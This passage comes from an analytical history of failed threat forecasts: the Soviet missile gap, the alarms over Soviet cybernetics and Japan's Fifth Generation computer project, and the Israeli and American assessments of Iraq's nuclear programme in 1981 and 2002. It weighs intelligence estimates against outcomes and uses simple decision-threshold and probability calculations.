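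The Senate reacted badly to the change from estimating what the Soviet Union could do to forecasting what it would do. After two years of testimony based on the first approach, the new forecast looked like an attempt to dismiss the problem. In 1959 the defence secretary had said that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and in January 1960 his successor said there was no gap. A week later Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, called in Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, to explain why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

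The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) gave an estimate of Soviet missile launchers well above what the analysts had evidence for. They had not found the missile factory, but they calculated that a single large one could have supplied 125 to 200 missiles for operational use. They had examined about 100 suspected areas and rejected most of them. They thought two to four sites were probably operating, with perhaps four or six launchers each, or 8 to 24 in total. They then raised the estimate to between 50 and 100 launchers, largely to allow for sites they might have missed. Three months later, with much better photographs, they put the number at 10 to 25, which suggests that most of the error in June came from that allowance.

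### The services and their budgets

The Air Force gave the highest forecasts. Its intelligence chief, General James Walsh, argued in 1960 that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority", not just the ability to deter an attack. He therefore expected them to have 880 launchers by mid-1964. The Army and Navy gave the lowest forecasts. Each service's forecast suited its own interests. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run, while a small Soviet force would leave more money for soldiers and ships. CIA analysts discounted the low figures partly for this reason. They also remembered that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe in the Soviet atomic bomb.

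The Army had an interest in the dispute, but its intelligence chief made the best argument in it. In August 1960 he said that much of the evidence was negative, meaning that people had looked for missiles and not found them, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation" (*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, State Department Office of the Historian). His own forecast for mid-1963 was still more than twice the true number, and six months before he made this argument, the Army and Navy had accepted a figure of about 140 for mid-1961.

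Manufacturers also had a stake. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. He told Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to be president, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. In August 1958 Symington took Lanphier to see Dulles, whose staff had counted six ICBM tests. Lanphier did not believe the count, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so a country that had done six could not be about to deploy 100. His reasoning was sound, but he wrongly concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, when the error was in the forecast.

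Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice the error. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The last forecast RAND's analysts had seen was 500 missiles. They checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250, and thought this allowed generously for error. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 by mid-1961.

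### Looking for launch sites

After the Senate hearing, Dulles had the agencies review the evidence again. A working group from the three services, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began meeting in February 1960. According to the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), a memoir by one of its analysts, the group reported in April that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. The group had looked at about 95 places, many of them from a list the Air Force had been slow to share. Apart from Tyuratam, it rated none as probable sites and four as possible.

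This should have lowered the forecast much more than it did. In August Dulles still favoured an estimate of 400 launchers by mid-1963. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so his analysts could not rule out missile sites elsewhere. The flights had stopped after Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on its way to Plesetsk on 1 May.

Showing that the Soviet Union had few missiles required searching almost everywhere they might be, which the Corona reconnaissance satellite made possible. Its first successful mission, in August 1960 on the fourteenth attempt, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In the summer of 1961, Corona photographs revealed two ICBM complexes and showed that many suspected sites were not ICBM sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United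 States, had also told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. His account agreed with the photographs, though it would not have settled the question alone.

The agencies corrected their estimate on 21 September 1961 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (published by the State Department's Office of the Historian). They now thought Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model. The first model was enormous, had to travel by rail, and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again, believing that the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

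### Kennedy, Minuteman and the Soviet response

John Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, saying that the United States was losing the missile race through "complacent miscalculations" and penny-pinching (quoted in Military Wiki). The NSA analyst defends Kennedy by saying he only repeated what the intelligence agencies believed. That is partly fair, but leading Democrats took their figures from Symington, who took his from the Air Force, and by 1960 the other agencies' forecasts were falling. Eisenhower was unconvinced by the gap because he had asked Goodpaster what had happened to the bomber gap and learned how analysts had produced it. He could not explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2.

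In March 1961, Kennedy sped up production of Minuteman, an ICBM kept in underground silos, and Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. Six months later, the agencies corrected their estimate. The United States then had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. Kennedy did not reverse his decision, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen.

There was a reasonable case for part of this buildup. In September 1961 the agencies still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or more a year from about 1963. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND had also argued, in a widely read 1959 article, that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive a surprise attack, not how many missiles each side had. Silos and submarines protected missiles whatever the size of the Soviet force, so they were worth having even if the forecast was wrong. But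 this argument does not justify building 1,000 Minutemen rather than a few hundred. Bargaining between the White House, the armed services and Congress probably influenced that number as much as any estimate of Soviet strength did.

The Bulletin goes further and argues that the American sprint was unnecessary and hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It is right that the sprint wasn't needed to close a gap. Its claim about timing is harder to accept, because the United States had begun work on the Atlas before Sputnik and both countries were going to have ICBMs in the 1960s. Better intelligence might have led to fewer missiles, or later ones. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) makes the more modest claim that the episode helped set patterns that lasted through the Cold War.

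In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, ended Khrushchev's bluff by announcing in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Khrushchev did have many medium-range missiles, with 250 to 300 launchers by the September estimate, but from Soviet territory they could reach Europe and not the United States. In 1962 he sent missiles of this kind to Cuba, from which they could reach the United States. Historians still argue over whether he mainly wanted to protect Cuba or to repair the nuclear balance. After he had to withdraw the missiles, the Soviet Union built ICBMs quickly, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States. American policy was not the only cause of this buildup, since Penkovsky had warned in 1961, before most of the Minutemen existed, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

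### The case for the estimators

The CIA's own *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous". The analysts had a hard job because the Soviet Union moved missile equipment at night and gave missile troops false postal addresses. Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs had begun, and CIA officials accepted this as fact. About 80 per cent of the missile's test flights between 1957 and 1960 succeeded, so it was natural to expect the Soviet Union to deploy it widely. No photograph taken in 1958 could have revealed the Soviet decision not to do so.

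Khrushchev also deserves some of the blame for the American buildup. He exaggerated Soviet missile strength to hide his country's weakness, whereas a state that is secretly arming wants its rival to think it weak. Any analyst who discounted his boasts risked underestimating a nuclear threat.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a note in February 1961 that appears in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He wrote that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that he would rather have given no numbers at all. But because the ICBM was "the single unanswerable threat to US security", he felt the agencies had to give them. In the same file, Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, argues that the estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, since the agencies did not publish them or compare them with American plans.

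Kent was probably right that the agencies had to give numbers, but they could have given wider ranges. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, and every agency agreed that more than 200 was unlikely. The low end of that range was 35 times the true number. Everyone assumed the programme was large, so the range mostly reflected disagreement about how large. It would have started at a handful of launchers if it had also reflected Kent's doubts.

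In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, proposed that the agencies give two figures: the probable Soviet force and the largest force the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers. Giving both figures would at least have stopped readers from confusing a worst case with a best guess, as the Admiralty had done in 1909. Hilsman did not ask for the smallest force the evidence allowed, which would have been closest to the truth.

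## Soviet cybernetics and Japan's Fifth Generation computers

On 20 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's special assistant Arthur Schlesinger warned that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He wrote that self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries by 1970, and that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". Kennedy responded by setting up a panel of experts. Twenty years later, a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers caused similar alarm, and governments and companies in the United States and Britain responded by spending well over a billion dollars on research. Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan built the machines its rivals feared.

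### A computer network for the Soviet economy

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to correct it. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) shows that the Soviet press under Stalin called cybernetics a pseudo-science mostly because it was American. After Stalin died, Soviet scientists revived it, and in 1961 the Communist Party listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. Some economists came to see the planned economy as a single feedback system, in which computers would compare each factory's output with the plan and show planners what to correct.

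In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kiev, proposed a national computer network. P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, named after the project's Russian initials, describes three levels: a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 more in other major cities, and up to 20,000 terminals at important workplaces, all linked by the existing telephone system. Glushkov also hoped that electronic payments would eventually replace money. He estimated the cost at 100 billion roubles or more and expected a fivefold return on the first fifteen years' investment.

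### What the CIA reported

The CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics reported that computerised production might raise Soviet productivity enough to disrupt world markets. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that the task force's head, John Ford, was briefing senior officials at the defence secretary's house when news of the missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later Ford sent Schlesinger a summary, writing as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position on the subject.

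In November Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare American and Soviet work. Wiesner's experts included the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had already concluded that the Soviets were doing no more mathematical planning than American corporations were doing collectively. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who also took part, recalled that the panel called the CIA's document "a fairy story". He said that if they had found a real danger, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years. That makes their verdict more credible than the Air Force's missile forecasts, which favoured the Air Force's own budget. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

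The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination, but the CIA's reports continued. One in 1964 said that a site had been selected for the network's Moscow headquarters and that architects were drawing up plans. In fact the institute developing the system had a few crowded rooms and no computer. It got its first one in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. A 1965 report said that computer centres would be connected regionally by 1967, yet in 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers.

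Gerovitch thinks the analysts confused the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists with government policy. He is broadly right, although the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) is more careful than his quotations from it suggest. It called the network the most significant planned use of cybernetics and counted more than 100 new computer centres, some of which might join the network. But it said that the Soviets were "still at an early stage", that their best new computer would take years to become widely available, and that weak industrial production was holding them back. The analysts relied heavily on Soviet publications, which were a good guide to what scientists wanted but not to what ministries would pay for.

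### Why the Soviet Union never built it

The network needed information from institutions that gained power by keeping it to themselves. The military had blocked an earlier proposal in 1959, partly because it did not want to share information with civilian planners. In the mid-1960s, economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open its own network to civilian use. According to Baltic Worlds, the ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for while the economists were getting nothing, and that if they cooperated, neither would get any. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the project as a threat to his ministry. According to *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008), liberal economists were also part of the dispute, and some objected to so much central control.

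On 1 October 1970 Glushkov took his plan to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership. The United States had launched ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a year earlier, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. The Politburo refused to pay for the full network, and the next year's party congress endorsed only local systems. Each ministry then built its own, incompatible with the others. These systems increased the number of documents in circulation from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015).

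*How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016) argues that the Americans succeeded through state subsidies and collaboration, while the Soviet projects failed because self-interested institutions competed without restraint. This explains the politics well, but Soviet industry would have struggled to equip the network even if the ministries had cooperated. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at between three and more than ten years, depending on the type of equipment, and forecast that it would grow.

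The scare may have helped American research a little. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded AI generously, and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the programme, also worked in Wiesner's office. New East Digital Archive says rumours of Soviet plans made the United States redouble its efforts on ARPANET. This is doubtful, because Licklider had described a network of computers in 1960, and ARPANET's original purpose was to let research groups share machines.

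### Japan's plan for intelligent computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, so named because its machines would follow four generations built from vacuum tubes, transistors and two kinds of integrated circuit. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) recalled early expectations of a multibillion-dollar effort, comparable to the moon landings, to build a computer that could think and talk and to leapfrog American technology. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the actual budget much lower, at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, with around 100 young engineers.

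The project relied on logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. In most other programming languages, the programmer writes out the steps the computer should follow. Suppose a logic program contains the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, and the rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. If a user asks whether Kyoto is in Asia, the computer finds the rule, checks both facts and answers yes. A rule can have many conditions, and a question can match many rules, so several processors could work on different parts of the problem at once.

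Japan's planners wanted to write down expert knowledge as facts and rules and run them on hundreds of processors designed for logic. They hoped for between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, thousands of times more than existing machines could perform.

### The forecast and the responses

In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan's plan could let it dominate the computer industry. They argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth, and that Japan could be the first to sell machines that reasoned with it. They called for a large American programme in response. They also argued that Japan could win the market even if it achieved only part of its plan, which made their forecast hard to refute by doubting the technology. Unlike Simon's panel, Feigenbaum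 stood to gain from the alarm, because he had helped found a company that sold expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

The forecast had some basis, since Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips after an earlier research programme that the same ministry had organised. But they had done so by making a known product better and more cheaply, and nobody knew how to make a computer that could reason about the world.

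The alarm helped to justify three large programmes:

- The Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency began in 1983, cost about $1 billion over ten years. It aimed to build a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help command a naval battle.
- MCC, a research consortium of American computer and electronics companies in Texas, spent roughly $65 million a year in the mid-1980s.
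- Britain's Alvey programme had a budget of £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest.

Japan's announcement mattered more than the book, which appeared after American companies had founded MCC and the committee behind Alvey had issued its report. The Pentagon also had military reasons to want better computers, but supporters of Strategic Computing used the Japanese project to help win Congress's support for the program. Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project.

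### Goals and results

| Goal in the early 1980s | Position at the end of the project |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second | The largest machines reached the bottom of this range at peak speed |
| Translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 per cent accuracy | Research prototypes only |
| Conversation with people by voice | Not achieved |
| A lead over the American computer industry | No successful commercial product; the ministry gave the software away free |

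The Fifth Generation project met its stated goal. *Aim of the Project*, published by ICOT, the institute that ran the work, defines that goal as new technology combining knowledge processing and parallel processing through logic programming. The Information Processing Society of Japan's IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of parallel machine from the project, the largest with 512 processors, and calls the system the world's fastest for processing knowledge. The project did not produce the thinking, talking computer that had alarmed other countries, most of which had assumed that the new technology would lead to one.

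### Why ordinary computers won

Part of the reason was economic. The Japanese machines used special processors made in small numbers, while American companies sold millions of general-purpose chips and used the income to improve them. If a special processor starts out ten times faster at logic but ordinary chips double in speed every two years, the ordinary chips catch up in less than seven years. Manufacturers with large production runs also learn quickly which parts of a process cause faults, as the CIA had observed in explaining why Soviet chips lagged. By the end of the 1980s, ordinary workstations could run logic programs well enough that few customers had a reason to buy a special machine. In a follow-up project, the Japanese researchers adapted their software to run on ordinary computers.

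The approach also had technical problems. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so the researchers adopted a language in which a processor chooses a matching rule and cannot go back. Parallel programs became easier to control, but programmers had to write much of the searching that Prolog does automatically.

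Faster inference would not have been enough, because people cannot easily write down everything they know as rules. Words have several meanings, and most everyday rules have exceptions. Researchers later made most of their progress in speech and translation by having computers learn from large collections of examples. The Japanese planners were right that AI would need many processors working at once, but the chips that made this cheap were developed for video games.

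### Whether the responses were worthwhile

Strategic Computing cost about 0.03 per cent of American military spending over the same ten years, and the mistaken forecast caused no deaths. The programme supported work on parallel computers, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, and researchers continued to use the results. Alvey got British universities and companies to work together, but it did little to make British industry more competitive.

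A fairly unlikely forecast can justify research that would be useful even if the forecast were wrong. Suppose a programme costs 10, would halve the risk of a loss of 100, and has no other benefit. The action threshold is then 10/50, or 0.2. If the research is worth 8 whatever the rival does, its net cost is 2 and the threshold falls to 2/50, or 0.04. A war would rarely have a separate benefit that lowered its threshold in this way.

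The responses still had drawbacks. Governments funded AI based on hand-written rules partly because Japan had, although a country worried about falling behind might have done better to try several approaches. The self-driving vehicle and the other military projects fell well short of what was promised, and in the late 1980s the Pentagon cut AI funding sharply, including for researchers who had promised much less.

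Better spying would not have corrected the forecast about Japan. The Japanese researchers published their plans and results and invited foreign colleagues to visit, but nobody could tell from this whether logic machines would become intelligent. Independent experts could at least have distinguished Japan's ability to build the hardware from its ability to build a thinking machine, as Wiesner's panel had distinguished Soviet plans from Soviet achievements.

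These cases are a poor reason to dismiss today's concerns about AI. In 1962 and 1982 people feared machines that nobody had built, whereas today's leading AI systems, including Chinese ones, already work. Japan's memory chips are a closer parallel. They were a real success, but observers wrongly took them as evidence that Japan would also lead in a different technology. Similarly, a country's strength in current AI is better evidence that it can build the next model than that it will gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

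## Iraq in 1981 and 2003

The false alarms about Soviet and Japanese computers cost only money, but two forecasts that Iraq would build nuclear weapons led to armed attacks. Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The cases are connected because Iraq hid its nuclear work after 1981, and when inspectors uncovered that work ten years later, American analysts began to assume that Iraq was hiding more than they could see.

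### What Israel forecast

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a research reactor that became known as Osirak. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel first tried sabotage, and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse that damaged the reactor cores before France could ship them.

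The day after the air raid, Israel's government explained its reasons in a statement reprinted in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). It said the reactor could produce bombs of the size dropped on Hiroshima, and that Saddam, by then president, "would not hesitate" to use them on Israeli cities. It also said Israel had to act before the reactor started up in July or September 1981, because bombing it after that would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. Israeli intelligence expected bombs within five years of startup, according to the Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981*. The government said it had attacked on a Sunday so that foreign experts would be away, and that none were hurt, but the raid killed a French civilian and ten Iraqi soldiers.

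The fallout argument was a good reason to attack in June rather than October, if Israel was going to attack at all. It did not show that June was the last chance to stop an Iraqi bomb, because Osirak could not run for long without French fuel, which France could cut off at any time. Israel had some reason to doubt that France would do so, since Iraq was an important oil supplier. Israeli opponents of an attack included Ezer Weizman, the defence minister, and Shimon Peres, the Labour Party leader. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, they feared that even a successful strike would only postpone the problem. Weizman resigned, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, took over his ministry.

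### What the reactor could have produced

Experts disagreed about how much plutonium Osirak could make in a year. The last column of the table assumes 5 kg of plutonium per bomb. Reiter gives this as the minimum for an advanced design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983, for a rebuilt reactor | 1 kg | 5 years |
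| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The CIA's figure of 1 kg assumed that Iraq would put natural uranium into the empty positions in the reactor core. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the agency explained that surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium might raise output to 10 kg. Israel's figure was therefore physically possible, but probably only with a blanket. The CIA strongly believed that Iraq could hardly build one without the French or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticing. Iraq would also have needed about six loads of French fuel instead of three or four.

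French technicians were always at the site and filed daily reports. Reiter estimates that making plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods, each weighing up to 20 kg, in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors away for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq could have expelled the technicians and inspectors, but it would then have had very little fuel for the reactor.

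Iraq could have reached a bomb faster by stealing the reactor's fuel. In 1980 France sent about 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a little over half of what a bomb needs. But *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) describes a declassified American cable about a meeting in Paris in July 1980, where a French official told American diplomats that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it. This made it unusable in a weapon. France had not told Iraq about the irradiation, so it could not announce it. It is unclear whether anyone told Israel, according to the National Security Archive's account of the papers, republished as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). Israel may therefore have bombed the reactor without knowing about the irradiation, one of the best reasons to think the reactor was safe.

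### Whether the raid delayed a bomb

Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, had been in prison since 1979. Three months after the raid, Saddam put him back to work, telling him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and that the goal was now a secret bomb. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes the increase as tenfold, so the exact scale is uncertain. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, because Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran.

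Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The deception worked, and in June 1983 the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau had made a better guess in August 1981, when it wrote that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in getting a bomb.

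Defenders of the raid note that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence Reiter considers the best, argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, is sceptical of such attacks in general but also accepts that the raid set back a young programme. USC Dornsife records that former President Bill Clinton said much the same.

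Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times as much as even Israel estimated. Iraq was also making progress with enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate out the part useful in bombs, and it planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. In any case, Iraqi scientists had not yet solved the problems of weapon design, so Reiter thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 with or without the raid.

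Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had wanted Osirak mainly to gain experience it could use later in a better reactor free of inspections. This counts in the raid's favour, because it destroyed a place to train people. Her conclusion that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991 seems overstated, because Iraq had only one working centrifuge.

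Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. His source is Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar" and whom a former co-author came to think was exaggerating. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, Israel's attack helped create the danger it was meant to remove. Even if Hamza was telling the truth, Israel had destroyed a slow route to a bomb that foreigners were watching, and Iraq replaced it with one that nobody outside the country could see. The war that followed Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 stopped the secret programme, but Israel could not have counted on that in 1981.

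### The October 2002 estimate

After that war, UN inspectors found and dismantled a nuclear programme much larger than outsiders had suspected. They left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed suspected weapons sites for four days in Operation Desert Fox. American intelligence then had few sources inside the country.

In September 2002, while President George W. Bush's government was already discussing war, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's later inquiry, the intelligence agencies had never written one on this subject. They finished the estimate by 1 October. The table compares its main judgments, from *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), with what the Iraq Survey Group,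 an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004.

| Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes | High | Iraq was developing missiles beyond the permitted range; the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and the others had lapsed |
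| US agencies are not detecting portions of these programmes | High | There was little left to detect |
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | No stockpiles, only some old chemical munitions from before 1991 |
| Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough bomb material | High | Iraq was making no effort to get the material |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No weapon, and no programme to make one |
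| When Saddam would use such weapons, and whether he would attack the United States or help al-Qaeda do so | Low | He had no stockpile to use |

Friedman and Zeckhauser define confidence as how sound a basis analysts have for a judgment. By that definition, some of these ratings are hard to understand. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons, but they also wrote that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile, which they still estimated at 100 to 500 tons. Their second judgment was that they were missing something, and no failed search could have counted as evidence against it.

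The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on nuclear weapons. It agreed that Saddam wanted them, but thought the evidence did not show a coherent effort to build one, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have one. The main evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme was its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the best technical experts, judged the tubes poorly suited to this. The State Department thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, because Iraq was ordering very large quantities, testing them in ways that did not fit centrifuges, and making little effort to keep the purchases secret. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Despite its doubts about the tubes, the Energy Department agreed with the majority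 that Iraq had restarted the programme.

Readers outside the government saw fewer of these doubts. In October 2002 the CIA released a public version of the estimate, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words missing from it. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction" programmes, while the public version stated this as fact. The classified text was itself less cautious than an assessment of December 2000. Gordon and Trainor, a journalist and a retired general who wrote a history of the war, found that much of the evidence on chemical and biological weapons was similar in both, but that the agencies had dropped the caveats.

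### Why the agencies were wrong

The clearest failure concerned biological weapons. The agencies stated flatly that Iraq had mobile factories for making germs. They relied mainly on an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The Silberman-Robb commission, which Bush appointed to investigate, found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to check his reports. Analysts had discounted early warnings about him, according to passages that Drumheller and Monaghan quote from the commission's March 2005 report.

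The commission called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. It blamed poor collection, analytical errors, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. Time's *No Holds Barred* noted that the commission also cleared the administration of pressing analysts to support its conclusions, but did not address whether senior officials had exaggerated them. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the inquiry omitted too much to show whether White House pressure had caused the failure. The analysts do seem to have believed what they wrote. In August 2003, after months of fruitless searching in Iraq, the CIA's director, George Tenet, said, "We stand by the judgments in the NIE" (*Statement by Director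 of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*).

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, thought the agencies' conclusion was a plausible inference from little direct evidence. Saddam had built such weapons, used chemical ones against Iran and the Kurds, lied about them and obstructed inspectors. Debs and Monteiro quote Jervis as writing that a responsible analyst could not have concluded that the programmes had ceased. He criticised the analysts for being certain and for not looking for evidence that would have disproved their view. They could have asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had disarmed, and whether they were already seeing it.

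They would have seen a dictator who still behaved as if he had something to hide. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his own people to remain unsure about his weapons. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that Iraq is arming, and thinks Saddam would obstruct inspectors with probability 0.9 if he were arming and 0.3 if he were not. Seeing obstruction should raise the analyst's probability that Iraq is arming to 0.75. But if Saddam were willing to bluff, and would obstruct inspectors with probability 0.75 even if he were not arming, the same obstruction should raise it only to about 0.55.

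Saddam may also have thought that bluffing was fairly safe. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) notes that the United States had responded to his obstruction in 1998 with four days of bombing. If he expected a similar response, America's skill at limited strikes may have made its threat of a full war less believable. This is a conjecture about Saddam's thinking, but it would explain why he took a risk that looks absurd in hindsight.

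### The one per cent doctrine

Many of Bush's officials feared that Iraq would give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Debs and Monteiro call the invasion of Iraq the prime example of this "one percent doctrine".

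A threshold of 1 per cent can be reasonable in itself. Under the threshold formula, it is correct when the loss that action would prevent is more than 100 times the cost of acting. In December 2002 the White House budget director expected the war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. At $50 billion, the invasion would have had to prevent a possible loss of $5 trillion, a little under half of America's yearly output at the time. A nuclear explosion in Manhattan might well have caused a loss that large.

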